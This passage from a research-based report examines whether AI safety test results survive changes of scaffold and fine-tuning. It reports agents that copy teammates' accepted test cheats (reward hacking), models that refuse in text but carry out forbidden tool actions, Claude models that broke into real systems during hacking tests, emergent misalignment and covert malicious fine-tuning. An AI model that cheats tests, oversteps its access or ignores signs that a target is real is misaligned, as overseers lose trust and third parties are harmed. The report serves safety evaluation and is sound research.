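|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (BBQ) | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| Sycophancy | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Harmful and harmless requests | −5 | 0 | +7 |

With the critic, models' accuracy on bias questions whose passage contained the answer fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent. The results behind the 7-point gain in the bottom row are also mixed. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused far fewer harmless requests, but Llama 4 refused only 83.2 percent of the harmful ones, down from 94.4 percent.

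The zero for sycophancy under map-reduce hides the largest disagreement between models. The table gives the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

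A uniform effect might look bigger for some models than for others, because those near the top or bottom of a scale have less room to move, but it can't move Opus down and Llama up. Anyone who chose Opus because it came first in the direct test would have got the third-best model under map-reduce.

One possible reason is that the model writes the sub-questions itself. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for about half of the items, and Llama for about a quarter. Llama resisted the user's view 12.4 percent of the time when it mentioned them, which is close to its rate without a scaffold, and 35.8 percent of the time when it didn't. Opus showed a similar gap (18.7 and 46.0 percent). Gringras calls this analysis exploratory, and it doesn't prove that the mentions caused the agreement. But it suggests that the same code can amount to a different scaffold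 for each model, because the model writes some of the prompts.

### Question format and scoring

Part of the loss under map-reduce comes from the format of the tests. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the calls that answer the sub-questions rarely receive the answer options. Gringras traced 150 questions, half of which had recognizable options, and found options in only 8 of the 423 inputs to those calls. The final call receives the options again, but it has to choose one using answers that were usually produced without them.

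For 200 questions about bias and misconceptions, Gringras then added the options to every call. This recovered 91 percent of the loss for Opus, between 40 and 66 percent for GPT-5.2, Mistral and DeepSeek, and none of it for Llama.

Question format affects results even without a scaffold. A separate test gave five models 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. Switching from multiple-choice to open-ended raised the share of safe answers from 94.3 to 99.2 percent on bias and from 33.7 to 53.3 percent on sycophancy, but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 85.4 to 76.2 percent. The format also changed which model looked best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus on the multiple-choice questions (57.1 versus 42.1 percent) but lower on the open-ended ones (60.0 versus 75.0 percent).

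The scoring changed along with the format, so these gaps don't measure a change in the models' safety. A program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The scoring method alone can determine a result, and Gringras reports that a simple keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings in the study.

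The wording of a scaffold's instructions also matters. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and varied the strictness of the instructions to look for bias. The strictest version lowered accuracy on BBQ for all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). Strict instructions to look for misconceptions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA for all six, by between 0.4 and 18.7 points. This is the closest the study comes to a uniform shift, since every model moved in the same direction on each benchmark, but the size of the change varied too much to help a buyer much in correcting a model's score.

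### How much belongs to the model?

Gringras also divided the variation in the scores among its sources. The share for scaffolds, for example, is the variance of the scaffold averages divided by the variance of all the scores:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model and benchmark in combination | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold and benchmark in combination | 1.5% |
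| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Model and scaffold in combination | 0.5% |
| Everything else, including differences between questions | 77.6% |

Differences between scaffolds account for only about 0.5 percent of the variance in scores, even though one scaffold causes an extra failure in every 14 questions. The share is small because scores on individual answers vary much more than scaffold averages do. Each answer scores 0 or 1, and the overall average is about 0.74, so the total variance is about 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.19. The four scaffold averages (75.9, 75.1, 75.0 and 68.6 percent) have a variance of only about 0.0009, which is roughly 0.5 percent of the total.

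For the same reason, the model's own 1.5 percent is not the share of safety that is in the weights. Looking only at the differences between models is more informative. Differences that persist across scaffolds add up to 3.4 percent, from the rows for the model and for model and benchmark in combination. Differences that depend on the scaffold add up to 1.3 percent, from the row for model and scaffold in combination and a further 0.8 percent or so that Gringras traces to all three factors acting together. By this rough count, nearly three quarters of the differences between the models carried over from one scaffold to another.

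That is the best evidence in the study for relying on a model certificate, though two of the three scaffolds left the question intact and changed little on average. The evidence also doesn't justify a single safety score. Gringras estimated how reliably such a score would distinguish the models across scaffolds and benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be anything from useless to very good.

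The study has other limits. Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, although the loss under map-reduce is still 5.6 points without Opus. The four benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, and a model's scores on them may not predict whether it would help with a weapon or deceive its user.

### One instruction, three models

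Vishwarupe and colleagues studied a different property, whether an answer helps the user check it, and also found that a scaffold's effect depends on the model. They gave 15 medical, legal and technical prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout under each of four scaffolds, producing 180 transcripts. The scaffolds were system prompts of the four kinds in the earlier lisinopril example (plain, clarifying, planning and verifying). Two coders scored each transcript from 0 to 2 without knowing which scaffold had produced it.

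On the 12 prompts that left out important details, telling Claude to help with verification raised its average score for giving that help from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four scaffolds. Llama did best with the plain prompt, at 1.25, and scored 0.50 when told to help with verification.

In the paper's illustrative lisinopril dialogues, GPT-4o follows the verification scaffold's instructions, but in the blinded experiment the same scaffold made no measurable difference to that model. A vendor who based a system profile on the sample dialogue would have claimed a feature that the product mostly lacked.

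Each average comes from only 12 transcripts, so Llama's apparent decline could be chance (p = 0.063). The contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is much clearer, since all 12 of Claude's transcripts reached the maximum. However, these scaffolds had no tools or memory, and Gringras's models used even their simple tools in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs with tool-use records, so neither experiment provides much evidence about a model that can act.

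### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model that refuses to describe a fraudulent bank transfer may still make one if it has a tool for transfers. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving five open-weight models matched versions of each request. One version was plain chat, and the others gave the model tools from finance, healthcare, education or law, such as one for changing a student's grade. A program checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as skipping a required authorization.

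Their main measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat:

Δ = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

A model that rarely refuses in chat therefore can't raise or lower Δ by that fact alone. The last two columns compare a neutral system prompt with one that adds explicit safety reminders:

| Model | Refused in chat | Δ overall | Δ, neutral prompt | Δ, safety reminders |
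|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, so a chat test would rank them together. With tools, Qwen was more than twice as likely as Llama to go ahead with something it had refused. Command R has the lowest Δ because it made a tool call on only 11 percent of harmful requests. Its low Δ is less reassuring than it looks, since every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety reminders helped Gemma a great deal and Mistral hardly at all, and a uniform correction would miss this difference too.

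Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. Earlier research had linked refusal to one direction in a model's activations. In four of the five models, the activation along this direction was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker activation predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the activation to its level in chat prevented between 13 and 90 percent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call. The weights contain whatever produces refusal, but the prompt affects how strongly it operates.

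The prompts for the tool versions name specific tools, so some of the gap may come from wording. The models are also well behind the frontier of late 2026, and their scaffold had no memory or planning. But an earlier study, *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), supports the basic finding. All six models in that study sometimes refused a request in text while carrying out the forbidden action through a tool in the same run. This happened 219 times even with safety reminders in the prompt. Enforcing rules while the agent ran reduced information leaks in all six models, but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls.

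### Agents that read each other's work

A model's surroundings can include other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade tricks such as recognizing the test and returning the answer it expects. An honest agent could submit a program that failed that test, or stop and report the fault.

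Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7 percent of runs when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest submissions. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

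Even without a teammate, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. A vendor might add such a sentence to a prompt without thinking of it as a safety change.

Other models reacted very differently. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. If those runs were independent, the upper bound on its cheating rate would be about 3.5 percent. But most of Vaid's experiments repeated 14 problems six times each, so the true bound is probably higher. The result may not hold in other settings either. Vaid cites a study in which an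 earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The effect on Luna lasted about as long as the conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated. This supports clearing an agent's memory between tasks, as the certificate for medication checker 4.2 requires.

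Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates don't measure how common such cheating is in practice. The rates also varied by problem. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Still, anyone who certifies an agent for use in a team needs to test it while it can see teammates' work, including some bad work that the system has accepted.

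### Break-ins during tests

The surroundings can also change without the tester noticing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that the first three cases involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The fourth involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

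In the formula B = f(M, S, C), the testers had the model and scaffold they intended but were wrong about the context. The models' ability to break into systems carried over from the exercise to the real world, which fits the earlier point that findings about what a model can do transfer better than findings about what it tends to do. Tendencies are harder to infer from the test because attacking the target is correct in an exercise but seriously wrong outside it. A good score shows that a model can attack, but not whether it would stop on finding that the target was real. In these cases the models did not stop, and Anthropic judged their behavior misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

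The incidents are weaker evidence about products on sale. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models in the first three cases were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking. The same was true of Mythos 5 in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where it took unauthorized actions after the testers intentionally gave it internet access.

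Even afterwards, it was hard to tell which tests had internet access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set with access, which it found while preparing transcripts for METR. A certificate that says "tested without internet access" should therefore state how the tester checked this.

### Which prediction fits best?

The evidence suggests that scaffolds change behavior differently in different models. Map-reduce had opposite effects on sycophancy in Opus and Llama, and the verification prompt greatly changed Claude's answers but not GPT-4o's. After a cheat was accepted, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose by 77 points, while Opus 5.5's stayed at zero. These results rule out strictly stable behavior, but stability is still a reasonable approximation when a scaffold passes on the whole question and adds little. A model certificate is therefore most useful to a buyer whose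 product resembles the test.

However, these researchers chose scaffolds and tasks that were likely to reveal differences. They have shown that large model-specific shifts occur, but not how often in ordinary products.

A better test would draw, say, ten scaffolds at random from products in use, keep their real tools, and combine each with ten models. The testers would score every combination the same way, on actions as well as words, and include at least one serious property, such as unauthorized access in a sealed environment. They would then estimate a_M and b_S from some of the combinations, use their sum to predict the scores of the rest, and measure the error.

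Suppose they ran each combination 400 times. The comparison that matters is the change in one model minus the change in another, which involves four measured rates. In the worst case, with independent runs and rates near 50 percent, its margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 / 400) ≈ 0.098

or about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a difference like the 35.6 points between Opus and Llama, and the whole grid would take 40,000 runs for each property, fewer than Gringras scored in total.

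If the predictions were usually within a few points, developers could publish a model's score with a table of corrections, and buyers could skip many of their own tests. This method would have failed on Gringras's sycophancy questions. Adding map-reduce's average effect of 0.4 points to the direct scores gives 49.4 percent for Opus and 11.4 percent for Llama, which are wrong by 17 and 18 points.

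The grid would also miss rare failures. Its 400 runs per combination would be too few to support a limit as strict as the medication checker's 1 in 1,000. A hospital that needs such a limit for one product would do better to test that product.

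## Does a finding about a model survive fine-tuning?

Unlike a scaffold, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In the medication example, the software firm trained the developer's model (fingerprint 9f3c) on pharmacy notes to produce a derivative (51ab). According to the developer's certificate, 9f3c complies with fewer than 1 in 100 harmful requests. Since pharmacy notes are harmless, the firm might expect 51ab to refuse such requests just as reliably.

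Experiments since 2023 suggest the firm shouldn't count on a finding surviving fine-tuning. That year, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two harmless collections of instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful answers on average, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues recount in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025).

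### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to lower a loss L(θ), which is high when the model gives little probability to the answers in the training data. If the data contain no harmful requests, the loss doesn't depend on how the model answers them. Let R(θ) be the model's average probability of refusing a harmful request. A small training step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L, which changes R by about

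ΔR ≈ −η (∇R · ∇L)

If the dot product is positive, the same step that improves the task also weakens refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning has no term that prevents this.

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the damage comes from the new content or from the training process itself. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the model had written. Training on these did far less harm than training on the original answers. A likely explanation, based on the formula, is that a model already gives high probability to its own typical answers, so ∇L starts out close to zero on average and the weights change little.

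Researchers disagree about how fine-tuning weakens safety training. On one account, safety training affects a small set of directions in the weights, and broad training on a new task overwrites them. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* that other researchers contest this, having found no clean linear split between the changes that make a model safe and those that make it capable. Restoring safety without disturbing the new skill is easier if these changes are separate.

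### How much refusals change

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on each of four harmless tasks, such as sorting news by topic, with 9,000 examples per run. They measured the attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests. The average rate rose from 32.2 to 39.9 percent. Training Qwen3 1.7B to judge the sentiment of film reviews raised its rate from 28.6 to 53.3 percent, averaged over the three sets. GLM-4 9B became slightly safer after learning to sort news, and its rate fell from 23.1 to 20.2 percent.

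These researchers did their own fine-tuning. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, instead compared ten derivatives published by other people with their base models, using 1,000 prompts designed to get around safety training. The average attack success rate was 44.5 percent for the bases and 53.8 percent for the derivatives, and nine of the ten derivatives were worse than their bases. These averages aren't comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who used different prompts and scoring, but both studies found a rise.

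A buyer can't reliably estimate a derivative's score by adding the average rise of 9.3 points to its base model's score. For a Chinese-language derivative of Phi-4-mini, which went from 25.7 to 58.0 percent, the estimate would be 23 points too low. For a Russian-language derivative of Llama 3.2 1B, which improved from 40.5 to 32.1 percent, it would be about 18 points too high. A buyer who chose between these two derivatives by their bases' scores would have picked the worse one. Still, the correlation between base and derivative scores across the ten pairs is about 0.82, so a base's score carries some information about its derivatives.

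Seth and colleagues, who work at the company Lexsi Labs, varied the subject of the training data. They fine-tuned four models on up to five subjects and averaged the refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
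| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fine-tuning on mathematics did little damage to any of the models, while fine-tuning on general instructions did a lot to all of them. Code hardly affected Qwen but nearly eliminated refusals in the smaller Llama, so the subject of the data doesn't reliably predict the damage. Results also varied by test set. After training on medicine, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5 percent of the requests in one set and 22.1 percent in another.

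Each cell in the table comes from a single training run, so chance affects the result. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of each model, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fulfilled 73 percent of harmful requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. That gap is about as large as the average rises in the other two studies. Seed variation doesn't explain those rises, since they are averages across many models and fine-tuning made every model in Fraser and colleagues' main experiment more harmful. But a firm that has tested one fine-tuned model can't assume that a second run with the same data and settings will produce an equally safe one.

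Answers that count equally in the score can also differ widely in how harmful they are. In one example, the benchmark's automatic judge classified answers from a fine-tuned Llama and a fine-tuned Mistral as fulfilling a request for hate speech. Each counted as one failure, although the Llama's answer was essentially harmless and the Mistral's was highly toxic.

### An audit of public derivatives

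In November 2026, Han and Takahashi published *Safety Direction Adapter*, which includes a broader audit. They compared derivatives of two small models with their bases on 15 public benchmarks, and measured unnecessary refusals and general ability as well as safety. These are the average changes in points, where a negative number means that the derivatives did worse:

| Property | Llama 3.2 1B group | Qwen3 1.7B group |
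|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Refusing to help with hacking | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| General ability | −9.5 | −9.2 |

Han and Takahashi conclude that fine-tuning causes systematic losses but "not a uniform safety collapse". One Qwen derivative, trained to call software functions, scored 18.5 points higher on refusing harmful requests and 29.7 points lower on answering harmless ones. A tester who sent it only harmful requests would have reported an improvement.

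The Llama average covers eight models, but one of them is Meta's original Llama 3.2 1B from before instruction training, so it isn't a derivative of the instruction-trained model. Without it, the average loss on harmful requests is 3.1 points instead of 4.9. The sample is also small and hand-picked, favors well-documented models, and includes some that people had deliberately made less safe, so it can't show what share of all public derivatives are unsafe.

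The audit also checked whether a simpler measurement could replace testing each derivative. Han and Takahashi measured how far the activation direction linked to refusal had turned in each one. The amount it had turned was only weakly related to the overall loss, and some derivatives whose direction had barely moved did much worse than their bases. The descriptions that came with the models could not replace testing either.

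### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning sometimes does more than weaken refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code and found that it then misbehaved on many questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Later work found a similar effect from training on bad advice, as Egler, Schulman and Carlini describe in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025).

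Training on insecure code did not produce the broad misbehavior when the data presented the code as educational material. One explanation is that the model learns something general about the kind of assistant that would give such answers, and insecure code written to teach implies a different kind of assistant from insecure code written to sabotage. If so, a reviewer who checks only whether the code is safe would miss the context that affects how the model behaves after training.

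Because of emergent misalignment, tests in the product's own field aren't enough to support a certificate. If the pharmacy notes included a lot of careless advice, the harm might show up in answers about money or violence, and a firm that tested only drug questions would miss it.

General tests can also miss a problem in the product's field. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to make a credit-risk assistant. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 percent. But on prompts that invited unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3 percent to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7 to 95.8 percent. The original model already did badly on these prompts, so the general score was misleading even before fine-tuning.

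Their medical case is closer to the medication checker. A Llama 3.2 3B model fine-tuned on 8,000 doctor-patient conversations kept its score on medical exam questions, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0 to 57.5 percent. A firm that tested only medical knowledge would have missed this drop.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse changes its behavior but leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. A model that never learned this material should be harder to fine-tune for dangerous use, because the fine-tuning would have to teach it from the beginning.

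*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters by filtering text related to biological threats out of the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the total computation and suppressed dangerous knowledge about as well as existing safeguards added after pretraining. The paper reports that filtering also makes open models more resistant to tampering. However, the filtered models could still use harmful information supplied in the prompt. A claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge therefore applies to the model on its own, and might not hold for a system that can search the web or read a user's documents.

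The Chinese company Moonshot AI applied a related idea to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained with material on cyberattacks solved 90.5 percent of the tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version, trained without it, solved 81 percent. The share of failed tasks doubled, but the released model still solved far more tasks than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3 percent.

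Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company removed security data from the middle stage of training and from the later reinforcement learning, where the model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. K3.1 Pro could therefore retain whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original pretraining.

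The fall from 90.5 to 81 percent compares two models at one moment, so it doesn't show how durable the lower score is. To measure durability, a tester would have to train the released weights further and record how much training brings the score back to 90.5 percent. For ordinary refusals, at least, very little training can be enough to undo them, as Jiang and colleagues found with three small models.

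Moonshot AI said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). This is a more modest aim than durability, because it concerns only how the model compares with others at release. Even if K3.1 Pro meets that aim, someone could fine-tune its weights into a derivative that does not.

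### Screening fine-tuning jobs

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads training data, and the developer trains the model and hosts the result. The developer can therefore inspect the data, test the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it, and monitor its use.

Egler and colleagues measured how well an AI agent could do the first two. They fine-tuned OpenAI models in 13 ways, eight of them malicious and five harmless, and chose malicious datasets that ordinary content filters don't catch. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 investigated each job 20 times and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The table shows how often it caught malicious jobs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1 percent of audits of harmless ones:

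| Evidence available to the agent | Malicious jobs caught |
|---|---|
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The data, conversations with both models, and tests adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Some of the malicious models looked fairly safe on the standard requests because they misbehaved only in response to cues from their training data. Anyone who certifies a derivative should therefore ask to see the data as well as the model.

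A catch rate of 56.2 percent is useful, but a provider would still have many false alarms to check. If 1 in 1,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious jobs in every 100,000 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 19 would be correct. The false alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models.

Some of the errors came from real weaknesses that harmless training had accidentally caused. A provider looking for criminals would count these as false alarms, but a hospital would want to know about them. Egler and colleagues found that such cases remain hard to classify.

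When weights are public, nobody has to submit a fine-tuning job for screening, and the developer can't control downloaded copies. If a tester discovered that fine-tuning on medical notes badly weakens a model, a host could warn or suspend the customers who had done it, but the publisher of an open model might not know who had.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a developer's evaluation doesn't transfer to derivatives, and that the most capable models should not have public weights. The first claim is right about a limit such as 1 in 100, but it is too strong if it means that the base model's results are no guide to a derivative's, given the correlation across Behrouzi and colleagues' ten pairs. Public weights also help assurance, because outsiders can test the derivatives without asking permission. Both Behrouzi and colleagues' comparison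 and Han and Takahashi's audit depended on this access.

### Repairs after fine-tuning

A firm that finds its derivative has become less safe can try to repair it. Behrouzi and colleagues first identify neurons in the base model that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. They then train only those neurons in the derivative, using examples of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. This cut the average attack success rate of the ten derivatives from 53.8 to 0.8 percent, compared with 44.5 percent for the original models.

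Wang and colleagues' method needs less work for each new derivative. They extract a set of safety adjustments once for each base model. For each derivative, they then tune only one number per selected layer, which sets the strength of that layer's adjustment. Attack success fell by 11.5 percentage points on average, to about 28 percent, and accuracy on the new tasks hardly changed.

Seth and colleagues compared several kinds of repair using the same test. Their hardest case was the Llama 3.2 3B model trained on code, whose refusal rate had fallen from 78.1 to 13.6 percent. A quick arithmetic patch to the weights raised the rate to 68.0 percent. Repeating the fine-tuning with a safeguard built in produced a refusal rate of 89.0 percent, but this takes hours and requires the original training data. Training the finished model to unlearn harmful answers raised the rate to 99.1 percent.

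The highest safety score isn't necessarily the best, because a model that refuses everything would score 100 percent. Han and Takahashi's own repair raised safety above the level of the base models in both groups, but in the Qwen group the gains tended to come with a larger increase in unnecessary refusals or a larger loss of general ability. One method that Seth and colleagues tried left a model unable to solve any of the school mathematics problems it was tested on.

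A repair can also restore the general score without fixing the fault that matters to the customer. After the patch, the credit assistant refused 93.5 percent of general harmful requests, more than before fine-tuning, but 91.7 percent of its answers to the lending prompts still contained biased justifications. A further adjustment made while the model was running lowered this to 83.3 percent, well above the original 66.7 percent.

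Behrouzi and colleagues assume that attackers can only send prompts, and Han and Takahashi don't claim protection against people who hold the weights either. That assumption suits a hospital's supplier that keeps the repaired model on its own servers, but not one that publishes it. Repairing the weights also creates another new file, so the firm has to test again that the model still does its job.

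### What a derivative inherits

A finding that a model is dangerous is more likely to hold after fine-tuning than a finding that it is safe. If a tester found that 9f3c could break into networks, the firm should assume that the fine-tuned 51ab can too until a test shows otherwise. Fine-tuning on pharmacy notes may reduce some general ability, but it isn't designed to remove that skill.

A claim that a model can't do something carries over to a derivative only if the further training was too limited, or too remote from the subject, to teach the ability. K3.1 Pro is a derivative of K3, and without the data cuts, further training raised the hacking score from 33.3 to 90.5 percent. A certificate stating that K3 couldn't do most of these tasks would have been badly wrong about its successor. Moonshot AI used a great deal of computing power, and fine-tuning on a few thousand pharmacy notes is unlikely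 to have a similar effect. A developer could make an inability claim more useful by stating how much further training the testers tried, on what material, and whether the model still failed. A statement about what the developer left out of the training data remains true of the base model, but somebody may have trained the derivative on the missing material.

After fine-tuning, a firm needs new tests to support claims about the model's tendencies, including its refusals, unnecessary refusals, honesty and conduct in the product's field. The base model's score can help the firm decide which model to start from, but the limit in the base model's certificate doesn't apply to the derivative. For 51ab, the firm could send both models the same 299 harmful requests, along with harmless requests that sound alarming, difficult pharmacy cases, and questions on unrelated subjects to look for emergent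 misalignment. It would have to repeat these tests for every new fine-tuned file, even one made with the same data and settings, because the random seed also affects the model's behavior.

Software can send and score most of these requests, so repeating the tests should cost much less than the dummy orders, which take up pharmacists' time. The firm is also the natural party to run the tests, whoever is responsible for a modified model under EU law, because it has the fine-tuned model and the training data and knows what the product is for.

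## Does a sound process yield a safe product?

A firm that fine-tuned its medication checker every week would have to repeat its tests each time, and few outside testers could keep up. An auditor could instead confirm that the firm tests every release properly, and a hospital could infer from this that each release is safe. Regulators and buyers in other industries have relied on this inference for decades, so it can be checked against their record.

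### Industrial silicone in certified implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. EU law required approval from a notified body, a private certifier that the manufacturer chooses, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland. In 2010, the French authorities found that PIP had been making implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Thousands of women had received PIP implants.

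The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), known as Schmitt, sets out what the certifier had to approve. The certifier audited PIP's quality system, meaning the written policies, procedures and records for design, manufacture and final inspection. From September 2003, when breast implants moved into the strictest class of medical device, it also had to examine the maker's design dossier, which describes the product and how it will be made. After that, it had to inspect periodically to check that PIP was applying the approved system. The approvals therefore covered procedures and a design on paper, and did not include a test of the implants that left the factory.

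TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In those years it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone.

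The Court held that a certifier has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, although it may do all of these. But it must be alert, and if evidence indicates that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps needed to decide whether the certificate can stand. The Court also held that the certifier's role exists to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients can claim compensation. According to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a French court had already found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, while German courts had consistently ruled the other way.

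A duty to be alert is weak because a certifier who looks at neither products nor invoices will rarely come across anything alarming. Yet testing a small sample of products can expose a substitution like PIP's. If one implant in five had contained the wrong silicone, a laboratory that tested 14 implants drawn at random would have had a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.8^14 ≈ 0.96). The certifier would have had to draw the sample from a warehouse or a hospital, since a dishonest maker can prepare a good batch for an announced visit. The European Commission has since issued recommendations to certifiers on unannounced audits, for which it found no established practice.

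PIP is a single case of fraud, so it can't show how often certified processes lead to bad products. An honest firm might also make an unsafe product by following an approved process that was not good enough.

### The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot

In July 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began exploring whether trust in a software maker could replace part of the review of each medical product. Software makers update their products often, and the legal framework for medical devices dates from 1976. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes the planned steps: the agency would appraise the company, decide whether a given product needed a review before sale, shorten that review where it could, and then monitor how the product performed in use.

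According to the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), agency staff appraised the nine participating companies on twelve elements, including risk management, change control and testing. They also identified 250 possible indicators and metrics of how well a company works, in categories such as complaints, defects and rollbacks (withdrawals of a faulty update). Every product still had to pass the ordinary review. To test the new approach, the FDA planned to build mock applications that combined a company appraisal with a shortened product review, and to compare them with the ordinary review of the same product.

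The FDA concluded that it could use information about a company's development processes for many products at once, but that a company appraisal could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It was not ready to say which low-risk devices would need only an appraisal. The same limit applies to the medication checker, because a company might have excellent change control and still know too little about how its software handles kidney patients.

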